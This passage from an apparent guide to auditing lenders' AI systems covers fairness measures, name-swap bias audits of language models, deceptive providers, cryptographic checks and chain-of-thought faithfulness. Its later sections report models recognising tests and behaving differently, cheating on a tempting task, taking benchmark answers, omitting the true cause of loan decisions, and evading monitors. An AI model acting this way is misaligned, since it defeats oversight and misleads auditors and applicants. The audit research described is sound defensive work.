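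Datta and colleagues also measure the influence of several inputs together. This helps with the applicant whose income and postcode were each enough to get her refused, so that changing only one of them left the refusal in place. The auditor considers fixing the two problems in either order. Whichever she fixes second turns the refusal into an approval, so each input gets half the credit. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such numbers mean something only once the auditor has specified how she changes the inputs. Replacing inputs at random can create files that no real person would submit, such as one for a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

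These methods explain how the system uses its inputs, but ethnicity may have affected the inputs before they reached the lender. Suppose an applicant's ethnic group lowers her score in three ways, by these average amounts:

| Path from ethnicity to score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the ethnicity recorded on the file | | −2 |
| Through postcode | 30% likelier to live in a listed postcode × −20 points | −6 |
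| Through income | £4,000 lower income × 3 points per £1,000 | −12 |
| Total | | −20 |

An auditor who changes only the recorded ethnicity will find that the score changes by 2 points. With further queries, she can discover that a listed postcode lowers the score by 20 points and that each £1,000 of income raises it by 3. But she cannot learn from querying the lender's system that the group earns £4,000 less or is more likely to live in those postcodes. For that, she needs separate evidence about employers and housing.

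Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a definition that counts the whole 20 points. A decision is fair to someone, on their account, if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, with everything that her group membership affects also changed. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair when

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

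for every outcome y and every alternative a′, where A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group and X is the rest of her file.

The auditor first uses the file to infer the applicant's background characteristics, such as qualifications, then changes the applicant's group and works out what the rest of the file would have contained. If the applicant earns £24,000 and belonging to her group lowers her income by £4,000, the altered file lists an income of £28,000. Changing only the recorded ethnicity would leave it at £24,000.

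The two tests can give opposite results. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. An auditor who swaps the recorded race will find no effect, because the insurer doesn't use it. If the insurer instead uses both race and colour to estimate aggressiveness, it can correct for the difference in taste, at least in the simple linear case Kusner and colleagues consider. Its prices are then counterfactually fair, but an auditor who swaps the recorded race will see them change and may report discrimination.

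Counting every path is a strict standard. A lender would argue that income is legitimate to consider because people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. Kusner and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose job prospects suffered because employers were prejudiced, and their definition does not let the lender pass that disadvantage on. They also mention versions that permit some paths, but statistics can't determine which ones to allow. If the law allowed the path through income but not the other two, the lender in the table would have to answer for 8 points instead of 20.

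Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that an algorithm that meets Kusner's definition also approves every group at the same rate (an impact ratio of 1), and that an algorithm with equal rates needs only a trivial modification to meet the definition. If they are right, an auditor who insists on removing every causal path is in effect comparing approval rates between groups, and the causal analysis is useful mainly when some paths are acceptable and others are not.

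### What changes when a name changes

Auditors rarely have a causal model of society, so most of them change only the name or recorded race in a file. Critics object that it isn't clear what this change represents. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that before asking what would have happened to someone of a different race, one has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and how closely they should resemble the real one. Would she have gone to the same school, or grown up in the same street? Auditors who swap only the name assume, without arguing for it, that all such details would have been the same.

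A name can also suggest things other than race, such as social class, so an auditor who sees a gap can't tell which association produced it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of signal matters. They sent three language models 14.8 million requests for advice about healthcare, salaries and the law, and signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced clear differences in opposite directions. An auditor who relied on one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias in 32% of cases.

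When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified over 99% of explicitly labelled Black users but only 9% to 36% of those with distinctively Black names, depending on the list of names. A model that treats two names alike may therefore not have connected them with race. Conversely, the prose of an anonymised résumé can still reveal the applicant's identity, according to evidence from nine models cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

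These objections weaken negative results more than positive ones. If a lender approves a file under one name and refuses the same file under another, it gains little by arguing that its system was reacting to social class. If the decisions match, the auditor knows that those names made no difference but can't yet say much about race.

### Recent audits of language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the paired test on fourteen language models, with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model was asked whether to call each one back. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the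 1.6 points a field experiment found among large American employers.

Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured white names. Seven of the nine results remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave well pushed the models past equal treatment. This is plausible, but they didn't test it and had only one model from 2023. Two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.0 and 0.2 points, so release date is a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

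All the racial gaps would easily pass the four-fifths threshold. The largest, 3 percentage points on a callback rate of 42%, implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. One gender gap would narrowly fail. Claude 3 Haiku called back women 5.8 percentage points more often than men, and because it called back only about a quarter of candidates, the ratio is roughly 0.79.

Vohra and Ravikiran extended the name swap to lending and medical triage as well as hiring. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate applications, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56%. The models rated loan applications with Black names 0.045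 points higher on the five-point scale, and an auditor who had run only that test would probably have called the difference significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried to establish how large an effect they could have missed. A lender would have to do the same if the auditor presumed non-compliance. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models ranked some minority applicants 0.067 places lower. In hiring, after adding 12,000 more ranked applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, they could only have detected penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so they could have missed one as large as the earlier study found. When they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, they recovered the larger ones well, measuring 0.48 for a planted 0.50, but couldn't reliably distinguish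 the smallest from zero. Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured, so an auditor who doesn't vary the order could mistake this effect for bias.

Both studies gave the models very little context. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that adding context can change the results. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with altered names and told the models not to discriminate. In the simple version of the test, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2%. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4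 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9% when given text from Meta's careers page, and these gaps persisted after the researchers removed the text's language about diversity.

The effect was hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even when the résumés were anonymised, some models favoured members of alumni networks at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of similar networks at Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal other things besides race.

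The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested may have been fairer than these older ones, or they may have seemed so because the prompts were bare. We can't tell which from the two studies, because they used both different models and different prompts. An auditor of a lender's AI agent should therefore send her paired files through the agent as the lender has set it up, with its instructions, lending policy and supporting documents in place, because a clean result from the underlying language model alone would not show whether those additions introduce bias.

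## When input-output tests mislead, and how auditors respond

An auditor can reach the wrong verdict even if she builds her test files carefully and sends them through the lender's complete system. The errors may be too rare to appear in her sample. The lender may give her different answers from those it gives customers, or its AI agent may behave differently when it detects a test. The lender may also change the system after the audit.

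### Errors too rare to appear in a sample

An auditor who finds no errors in 3,000 random files can put the error rate below about one in a thousand, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. If the system gets a share p of all files wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^3000, and the 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

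which gives p ≈ 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3 and n clean trials give a limit of about 3/n. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong decisions in every million. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean files.

The limit is much weaker for small groups of applicants. If only 60 of the 3,000 files came from self-employed people, she can say only that the error rate for that group is probably below 5%. These limits also hold only if she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, the overall limit doubles to 0.2%.

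One remedy is to test where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. If the auditor draws all 3,000 files from self-employed applicants, the 0.1% limit applies to that group. She can also search for errors, such as by trying unusual combinations of income and debt. Finding one proves that the fault exists, but not how often it affects customers. If she finds none, she can't use the rule of three, because she didn't choose the files at random. Tests alone will rarely settle a claim about one-in-a-million errors, so she also needs records of the lender's real decisions or evidence about how the system works.

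### Answers meant only for the auditor

The rule of three also assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. The equivalent assumption in emissions testing failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. American regulators measured emissions in laboratories, and the cars' software recognised the test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on, so more laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and reported in 2014 that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the following year that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

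*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case. Meta, which owns Facebook, runs a public library of the adverts on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators were using, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. This removed real scams, but the regulators could no longer learn much from their searches about the scams that remained.

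An auditor of a lender is exposed to the same problem, especially if she has to announce the audit in advance. Very few false answers can change her verdict. Say she tests 400 files from real applicants, 200 from each of two ethnic groups, and the lender may have a gap in approval rates of up to 2 percentage points. Its system would approve 80 files from one group and 74 from the other, or 40% and 37%, so it should fail. If the lender reports two of the second group's refusals as approvals, that group's rate becomes 38% and the lender passes. Godinot and colleagues show that the number of false answers, m, needed to hide a violation is at least

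m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

where d is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap and n_min is the number of files from the smaller group. This follows because one changed answer can move a group's approval rate by no more than 1/n_min. In the example, 0.01 × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 files had come from the smaller group, a single false answer could have been enough.

The auditor can protect herself by including check questions, which are files whose true answers she already knows. The chance that at least one of them exposes a false answer is

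P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of files in the audit, k is the number of check questions and q is the chance that the lender can't pick a check question out from the rest. With two false answers among 400 files, 50 check questions and q = 1, this gives 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. She would miss the deception almost four times in five. To have a 95% chance of catching it, she would need to know the true answers to more than 300 of the 400 files, and by then she would hardly need to ask the lender.

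Check questions work better against large deceptions than small ones, and they work only if the lender doesn't know about them. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor who has collected her own examples of correct decisions. She checks whether a company's answers are fair and whether they are close enough to her examples to be believable. A company that knows her examples can always choose answers that pass both checks, so public datasets are useless here. Private examples help, but even an honest company's model will disagree with some of them. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, which lets a dishonest company hide some false answers. The lender's customers would be a particularly good source of examples if they shared their applications and the decisions they received, because the auditor could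 compare those decisions directly with the answers the lender gave her.

An auditor may struggle to gather enough realistic private records alone. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that several auditors, such as hospitals or employers, each query a model with their own records and share only the totals. But then the auditors have to trust each other. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two others who invented their totals could make a clearly unfair model look fair. As a defence, the researchers propose giving less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent from one round to the next.

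### Hiding the questions among others

Godinot and colleagues propose a remedy in which the company knows that an audit is happening but not which answers will count. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate files. The company answers all of them and locks in its answers with a cryptographic digest, so it can't alter them later. The auditor then picks some files at random and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval. She sends an encrypted request, and the company computes a reply without learning which answers she asked for. She learns no more about the model than she would from an ordinary audit of the same size.

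A dishonest company now has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. According to Godinot and colleagues, the number of changes that would let it pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ is

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin, which the company needs because the auditor's random selection might look less fair than the candidate set as a whole.

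Suppose the lender must answer 2,000 candidate files, with 1,000 from each group, and the auditor retrieves 400. To have a 95% chance of passing, the lender would need a safety margin of about 21 percentage points. It cannot build in that margin because the allowed gap is only 2 points. The most it can do is remove the 3-point gap, which takes at least 30 false answers, or 1.5% of the total, compared with 0.5% in the ordinary audit. At that rate, 50 check questions would catch the lender about 53% of the time.

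The example also shows a weakness of small audits. Even if the lender approved both groups at the same rate across the 2,000 files, a random sample of 400 would probably show a gap of more than 2 points. A fair and honest lender would fail by chance, so an auditor who wants to enforce such a tight limit needs a much larger sample.

Godinot and colleagues tested the method on three datasets by calculating what would happen if a company tried to hide half of its unfairness. In credit card customer data, with gender as the protected characteristic, the company needed 38 false answers in an ordinary audit and 152 in a hidden one. With 50 check questions, the chance of detection rose from 20% to 36%. In data about criminal defendants grouped by race, where there was more unfairness to hide, it rose from 68% to 90%. The method hardly helped with a hate speech dataset in which the smaller group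 made up 8% of the examples. The chance of detection there rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The cryptography takes little time. Each retrieval took about a millisecond from the smallest database in the tests and 3.6 seconds from the largest, which held eight gigabytes. But the company must produce answers for many more files than the auditor will see. The bigger limitation is that both sides know the candidate set, so a company can still falsify its answers for the whole set and treat everyone else differently. If the candidates don't resemble the lender's real applicants, passing the audit is also weak evidence of how it treats those applicants.

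### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen wrote software to recognise the test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This risk applies much more to the lender's AI agent than to its scoring model, which calculates a score from the fields on a form.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models. They collected 746 records of models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. They calculated how often a model would rate a random record from a test as more test-like than a random record from real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Models released since then may do even better.

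Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. The finding came from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

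Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice when nobody asks them. A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use at OpenAI, using long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one might expect. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and the direction of that effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

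*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model behaved better when told about the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line gave the model a hint about what the benchmark measured.

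Developers' own reports show how common the problem has become. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In the autumn, using tools that examine a model's internals, it reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor knows that many of the test results may not apply to real use but can't correct them.

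The most important tests may also be the most affected by test awareness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that signs of test awareness in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, were especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. Some evaluators have responded by refusing to draw conclusions. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model for a similar reason.

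Tests of ability can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but recognised the test and obtained the test's answers instead. A high score in those cases is weak evidence of how well the model searches.

An auditor of the lender's agent can reduce the problem by making her test files hard to tell from real ones. She can base them on real applications, with names and other identifying details replaced, and submit them the way customers do. But realistic tests are hard to build for language models. OpenAI researchers have proposed building tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages,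 how test-like such conversations seemed still depended on which company's model had written the original.

She can also run the same files with and without a statement that they are part of a test, and vary the description of what the test is for, to measure how much the agent's decisions change. Hsu and Arnesen suggest also comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in similar real situations, which OpenAI has begun to do. The auditor needs the lender's records for this, since she can't see real customers' files from outside. Researchers have also altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, but this requires white-box access.

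### Systems that change after the audit

Even honest answers can go out of date. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study, run jointly by Meta and independent scientists, of whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm increased political polarisation. Critics later pointed to discrepancies between the algorithm's behaviour before and during the study. A system can change without anyone meaning to deceive, for example when the lender retrains its scoring model or moves the cut-off, or when the company that supplies the agent's language model releases an update.

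The simplest check is to send the same files again a few months later. If a scoring model gives a different answer to an identical file, something has changed. If all the answers match, the lender may still have changed how it treats everyone else. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked how far apart two models could be and still give the same answers to every audit question. They considered models flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. For such models, they proved that the gap in approval rates between two groups could lie anywhere in a range whose width is

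2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited)

The gap must lie between −1 and 1, so the range of possible values is at most 2 wide. If the auditor has tested a tenth of each group, the range is still 1.8 wide. In the formula, the width depends only on how many files she tests from each group, so no strategy for choosing files can narrow the range more than picking the same number at random from each group.

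Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much unfairness a company could add after an audit of limited size. They assume that the company must keep its answers to the audited files but can otherwise decide as it likes. The increase in the gap it can achieve is at least

(N − B) / s_max

where B is the number of files the auditor can test and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions could be reversed to widen the gap, meaning refused members of the favoured group and approved members of the other.

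Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in each group and approves 400 in the first and 370 in the second. It could widen the gap by approving the 600 it refused in the first group and refusing the 370 it approved in the second, so N is 970. If the auditor tests 400 files, the lender can still add (970 − 400) / 1,000, or 57 percentage points, to its original gap of 3. This is the best case for the auditor, in which all 400 files belong to those 970 people. If she chose files at random, only about 194 would, and the lender could add about 78 points.

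Choosing files carefully helps an auditor who cares about changes to the gap in only one direction. The finding that no strategy beats random sampling concerns changes in both directions. An auditor who tests only the files that could widen the gap leaves the lender freer to reverse it.

These are worst cases that a lender would rarely want to reach, because it would have to approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other, regardless of who could repay. The results show that large changes are possible even when a lender passes an audit, but they don't show that such changes are likely. Knowing what kind of model the lender uses can also help a great deal. In the 2024 experiments, the audit constrained simple linear models tightly on the two larger datasets but left tree-based models much more room to change. An auditor therefore gets more assurance from the same number of tests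 if the lender can prove that it uses a traditional linear scorecard.

The auditor can also return unannounced with a new random sample. That would reveal a large change that the old questions missed, though only after the change had affected some customers. Regulators sometimes require companies to monitor their systems continuously for the same reason.

### Proving which model made a decision

Auditors can use cryptography to check more directly whether the lender still uses the model they tested. The commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules can also work for trained models. The lender commits to the model's weights before the audit, then attaches a proof to each test result and each decision about a customer, showing that the committed model produced it.

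Under this scheme, the two false approvals in the 400-file audit would fail because the lender could not produce valid proofs for them. The lender also could not quietly switch models after the audit, since it would have to publish a new commitment and the auditor would know that her results no longer applied. Both the auditor and the customers need to receive proofs. If only the auditor did, the lender could commit to a fair model for the audit and use a different one for its customers.

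Other proofs address fairness itself. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues list schemes that prove that a company trained a decision tree fairly, or that a model has been fair on the data it received while in use. They note that these schemes usually need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation, because the company has to prove each step of the model's arithmetic. In 2024 Haochen Sun and two co-authors presented zkLLM, a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. An agent may run its language model dozens of times on a single loan file. Proofs about the lender's much smaller scoring model should need far less computation. Another option is secure hardware, where a protected chip certifies which program it ran, but then the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

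Proofs about which model made a decision don't show whether the model is fair or the data is correct, and they cover only what the lender committed to. If the lender committed only to the agent's language model, it could rewrite the agent's instructions or switch credit agencies, and every proof would still be valid. The lender could also commit to the instructions, but no proof about software would reveal that a loan officer had overruled the result.

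## A system's own explanations as evidence

A cryptographic proof can show which model refused an applicant, but not why. To explain the refusal, the lender may give the auditor something its software produced, such as a list of the points the applicant lost on each field, a statement of what would have got her the loan, or the reasoning the AI agent wrote while handling her file. Points and what-if statements describe how the output changes with the inputs, so the auditor can check them with more test files. Written reasoning is presented as a description of the decision process itself, so it is more informative if it is true, but harder to check.

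### Points for each input

Feature attributions give each input a share of the credit or blame for a result. Many use the Shapley value, the same method that splits the blame when a low income and a listed postcode are each enough for a refusal. Suppose the lender approves scores of 600 or more. A typical customer scores 640 and the refused applicant scores 560. The auditor replaces the typical customer's income and postcode with the applicant's, first separately and then together:

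| Income | Postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 640 |
| Applicant's | Typical | 610 |
| Typical | Applicant's | 620 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 560 |

If she replaces the income first, the score falls by 30 points, and replacing the postcode then takes off another 50. In the other order, the postcode takes off 20 points and the income 60. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

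income: (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points

postcode: (50 + 20) / 2 = 35 points

These add up to 80, the difference between 640 and 560. The table shows that with a typical postcode the applicant would have scored 610 and got the loan. But a reader could easily take the 35 points attributed to her postcode to mean that she would have scored 595 and still been refused. Her income and postcode together lower her score by 30 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value divides those 30 points between them without showing that they come from the combination.

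The lender can also change the figures by choosing a different comparison. If it compares the applicant with a customer who has a typical income, the same postcode and a score of 620, income accounts for all 60 points of the difference and postcode for none. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor investigating postcodes should insist on a comparison in which the postcode differs.

A full application form has too many such combinations to try, so software usually estimates the shares. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, as fitting a simple model that predicts how a complicated one behaves near a particular input. Both tools assume that the effects of the inputs add up, which they don't in this example. Neither tool shows the steps the complicated model took to reach its score.

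### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. Say the applicant earns £24,000 and a typical customer earns £30,000. The extra £6,000 would add 60 points to her score, so if the score rises evenly with income, she would have needed £28,000 to reach 600. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan on that income, or with a typical postcode. Where the law gives her a right to an explanation, the lender has an obvious reason to prefer the one about income.

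The auditor can check the lender's statement by resubmitting the file with an income of £28,000. If the lender approves it, the statement is true, but the auditor still has to search for other changes that would have worked. A true statement can also be poor advice. If the applicant moves to a new job that pays £28,000, her years in her current job go back to zero, and the lender may reject her again because of the lower score for that field.

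Language models are poor at explaining what would have changed their own decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayne and others that models could not reliably name the smallest change that would alter their answers, and proposed changes that were too large or too small. The auditor should therefore use test files to find out which changes alter the agent's decisions, instead of asking the agent.

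### Planting a cue to test written reasoning

Most current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Nobody has a complete account of what produced an answer, so researchers test whether this text is faithful by planting one known influence and checking whether it appears in the text.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the usual version of this test on twelve models with downloadable weights. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as influential and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

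faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test, using six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor can't take detail as a sign of honesty.

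Young's own acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with an average of 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers. The rate varied little with the size of the model but a lot with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints based on unauthorised access to the answer key, but 35.5% of hints that they had chosen the answer themselves in an earlier conversation. The lender's agent might be in a similar position if it finds an earlier refusal in an applicant's file.

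These rates also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young's main judge was another language model, which assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which counted keywords such as "professor" as acknowledgements and sent only unclear cases to judges, gave an average of 82.6% on the same answers. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

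### A loan decision with the real reason left out

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions in loan decisions. They had a language model suggest details that might affect a lender's decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of her writing. They then made pairs of applications that differed only in one of these details and applied McNemar's test, as the auditor did with her thousand pairs of postcodes. If a detail had a significant effect, they checked the reasoning behind the decisions that changed.

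Across 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion rather than a majority one. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the model rejected one application, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An auditor who read either explanation alone would probably have accepted it.

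The 12.4% figure may make the reasoning look worse than it was. A model can give different answers to identical files, so some of the decisions may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence of religion to report. The method is too lenient in another respect, because it counts a detail as disclosed even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, called applicants' demographics "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that wrote this would pass even if demographics had influenced its decision.

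### Which text the auditor sees

A reasoning model produces a thinking text and then a final answer, and the two can differ a great deal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer and searched both texts for references to it. Only the thinking text referred to the hint in 55.4% of cases, and only the final answer did in 0.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models Young tested, a keyword search found references to the hint in 93% of thinking texts and in none of the answers.

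An auditor who gets only the agent's refusal letters is therefore reading the less informative text. She may need help from the company that supplies the language model to get the agent's thinking text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) left out closed models because their thinking text is not public. Its experiments also suggest that questioning the agent afterwards would be a weak substitute. Inserting reasoning into models' thinking text reliably changed their answers, but the models rarely mentioned that reasoning when asked to explain those answers.

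The source of the information matters too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked models for opinions, for instance on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them clues to the user's views. The clues came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an agent retrieves emails. Some were plain summaries of the user's views, and others were raw documents from which the model had to infer them.

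Gema and colleagues measured how often an answer followed the user's views without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the clue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, the other 40% show unrecorded influence, which is 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). In all fifteen models tested, the rate of unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came through a tool. It was also higher with raw documents than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

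The lender's agent gets payslips and credit reports through tools, mostly as raw documents. The study tested users' opinions rather than applicants' details, so the gap at the lender could be larger or smaller. A simple instruction may not close the gap. When Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between tools and messages shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the reasoning became less complete about clues in the user's message.

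### Whether newer models are more faithful

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, but this is not good evidence of progress because Young's hints were more explicit, Young's judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company hosting the model may have updated it in between. Comparisons within Young's study are more useful. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, well above R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B. This suggests that some developers' newer models acknowledge planted hints more often.

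OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports a change in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI found the newer model better behaved overall, but concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The 2026 evidence therefore doesn't show a general improvement, and an auditor needs results for the particular model the lender uses.

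### Useful without being complete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model performs a vast number of calculations in parallel, so any short account in words must leave most of them out. When the researchers let models generate more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. In such cases the text does help to produce the answer, but an auditor who reads it still won't learn about the hint, even if it is something she is looking for, such as the use of an applicant's religion.

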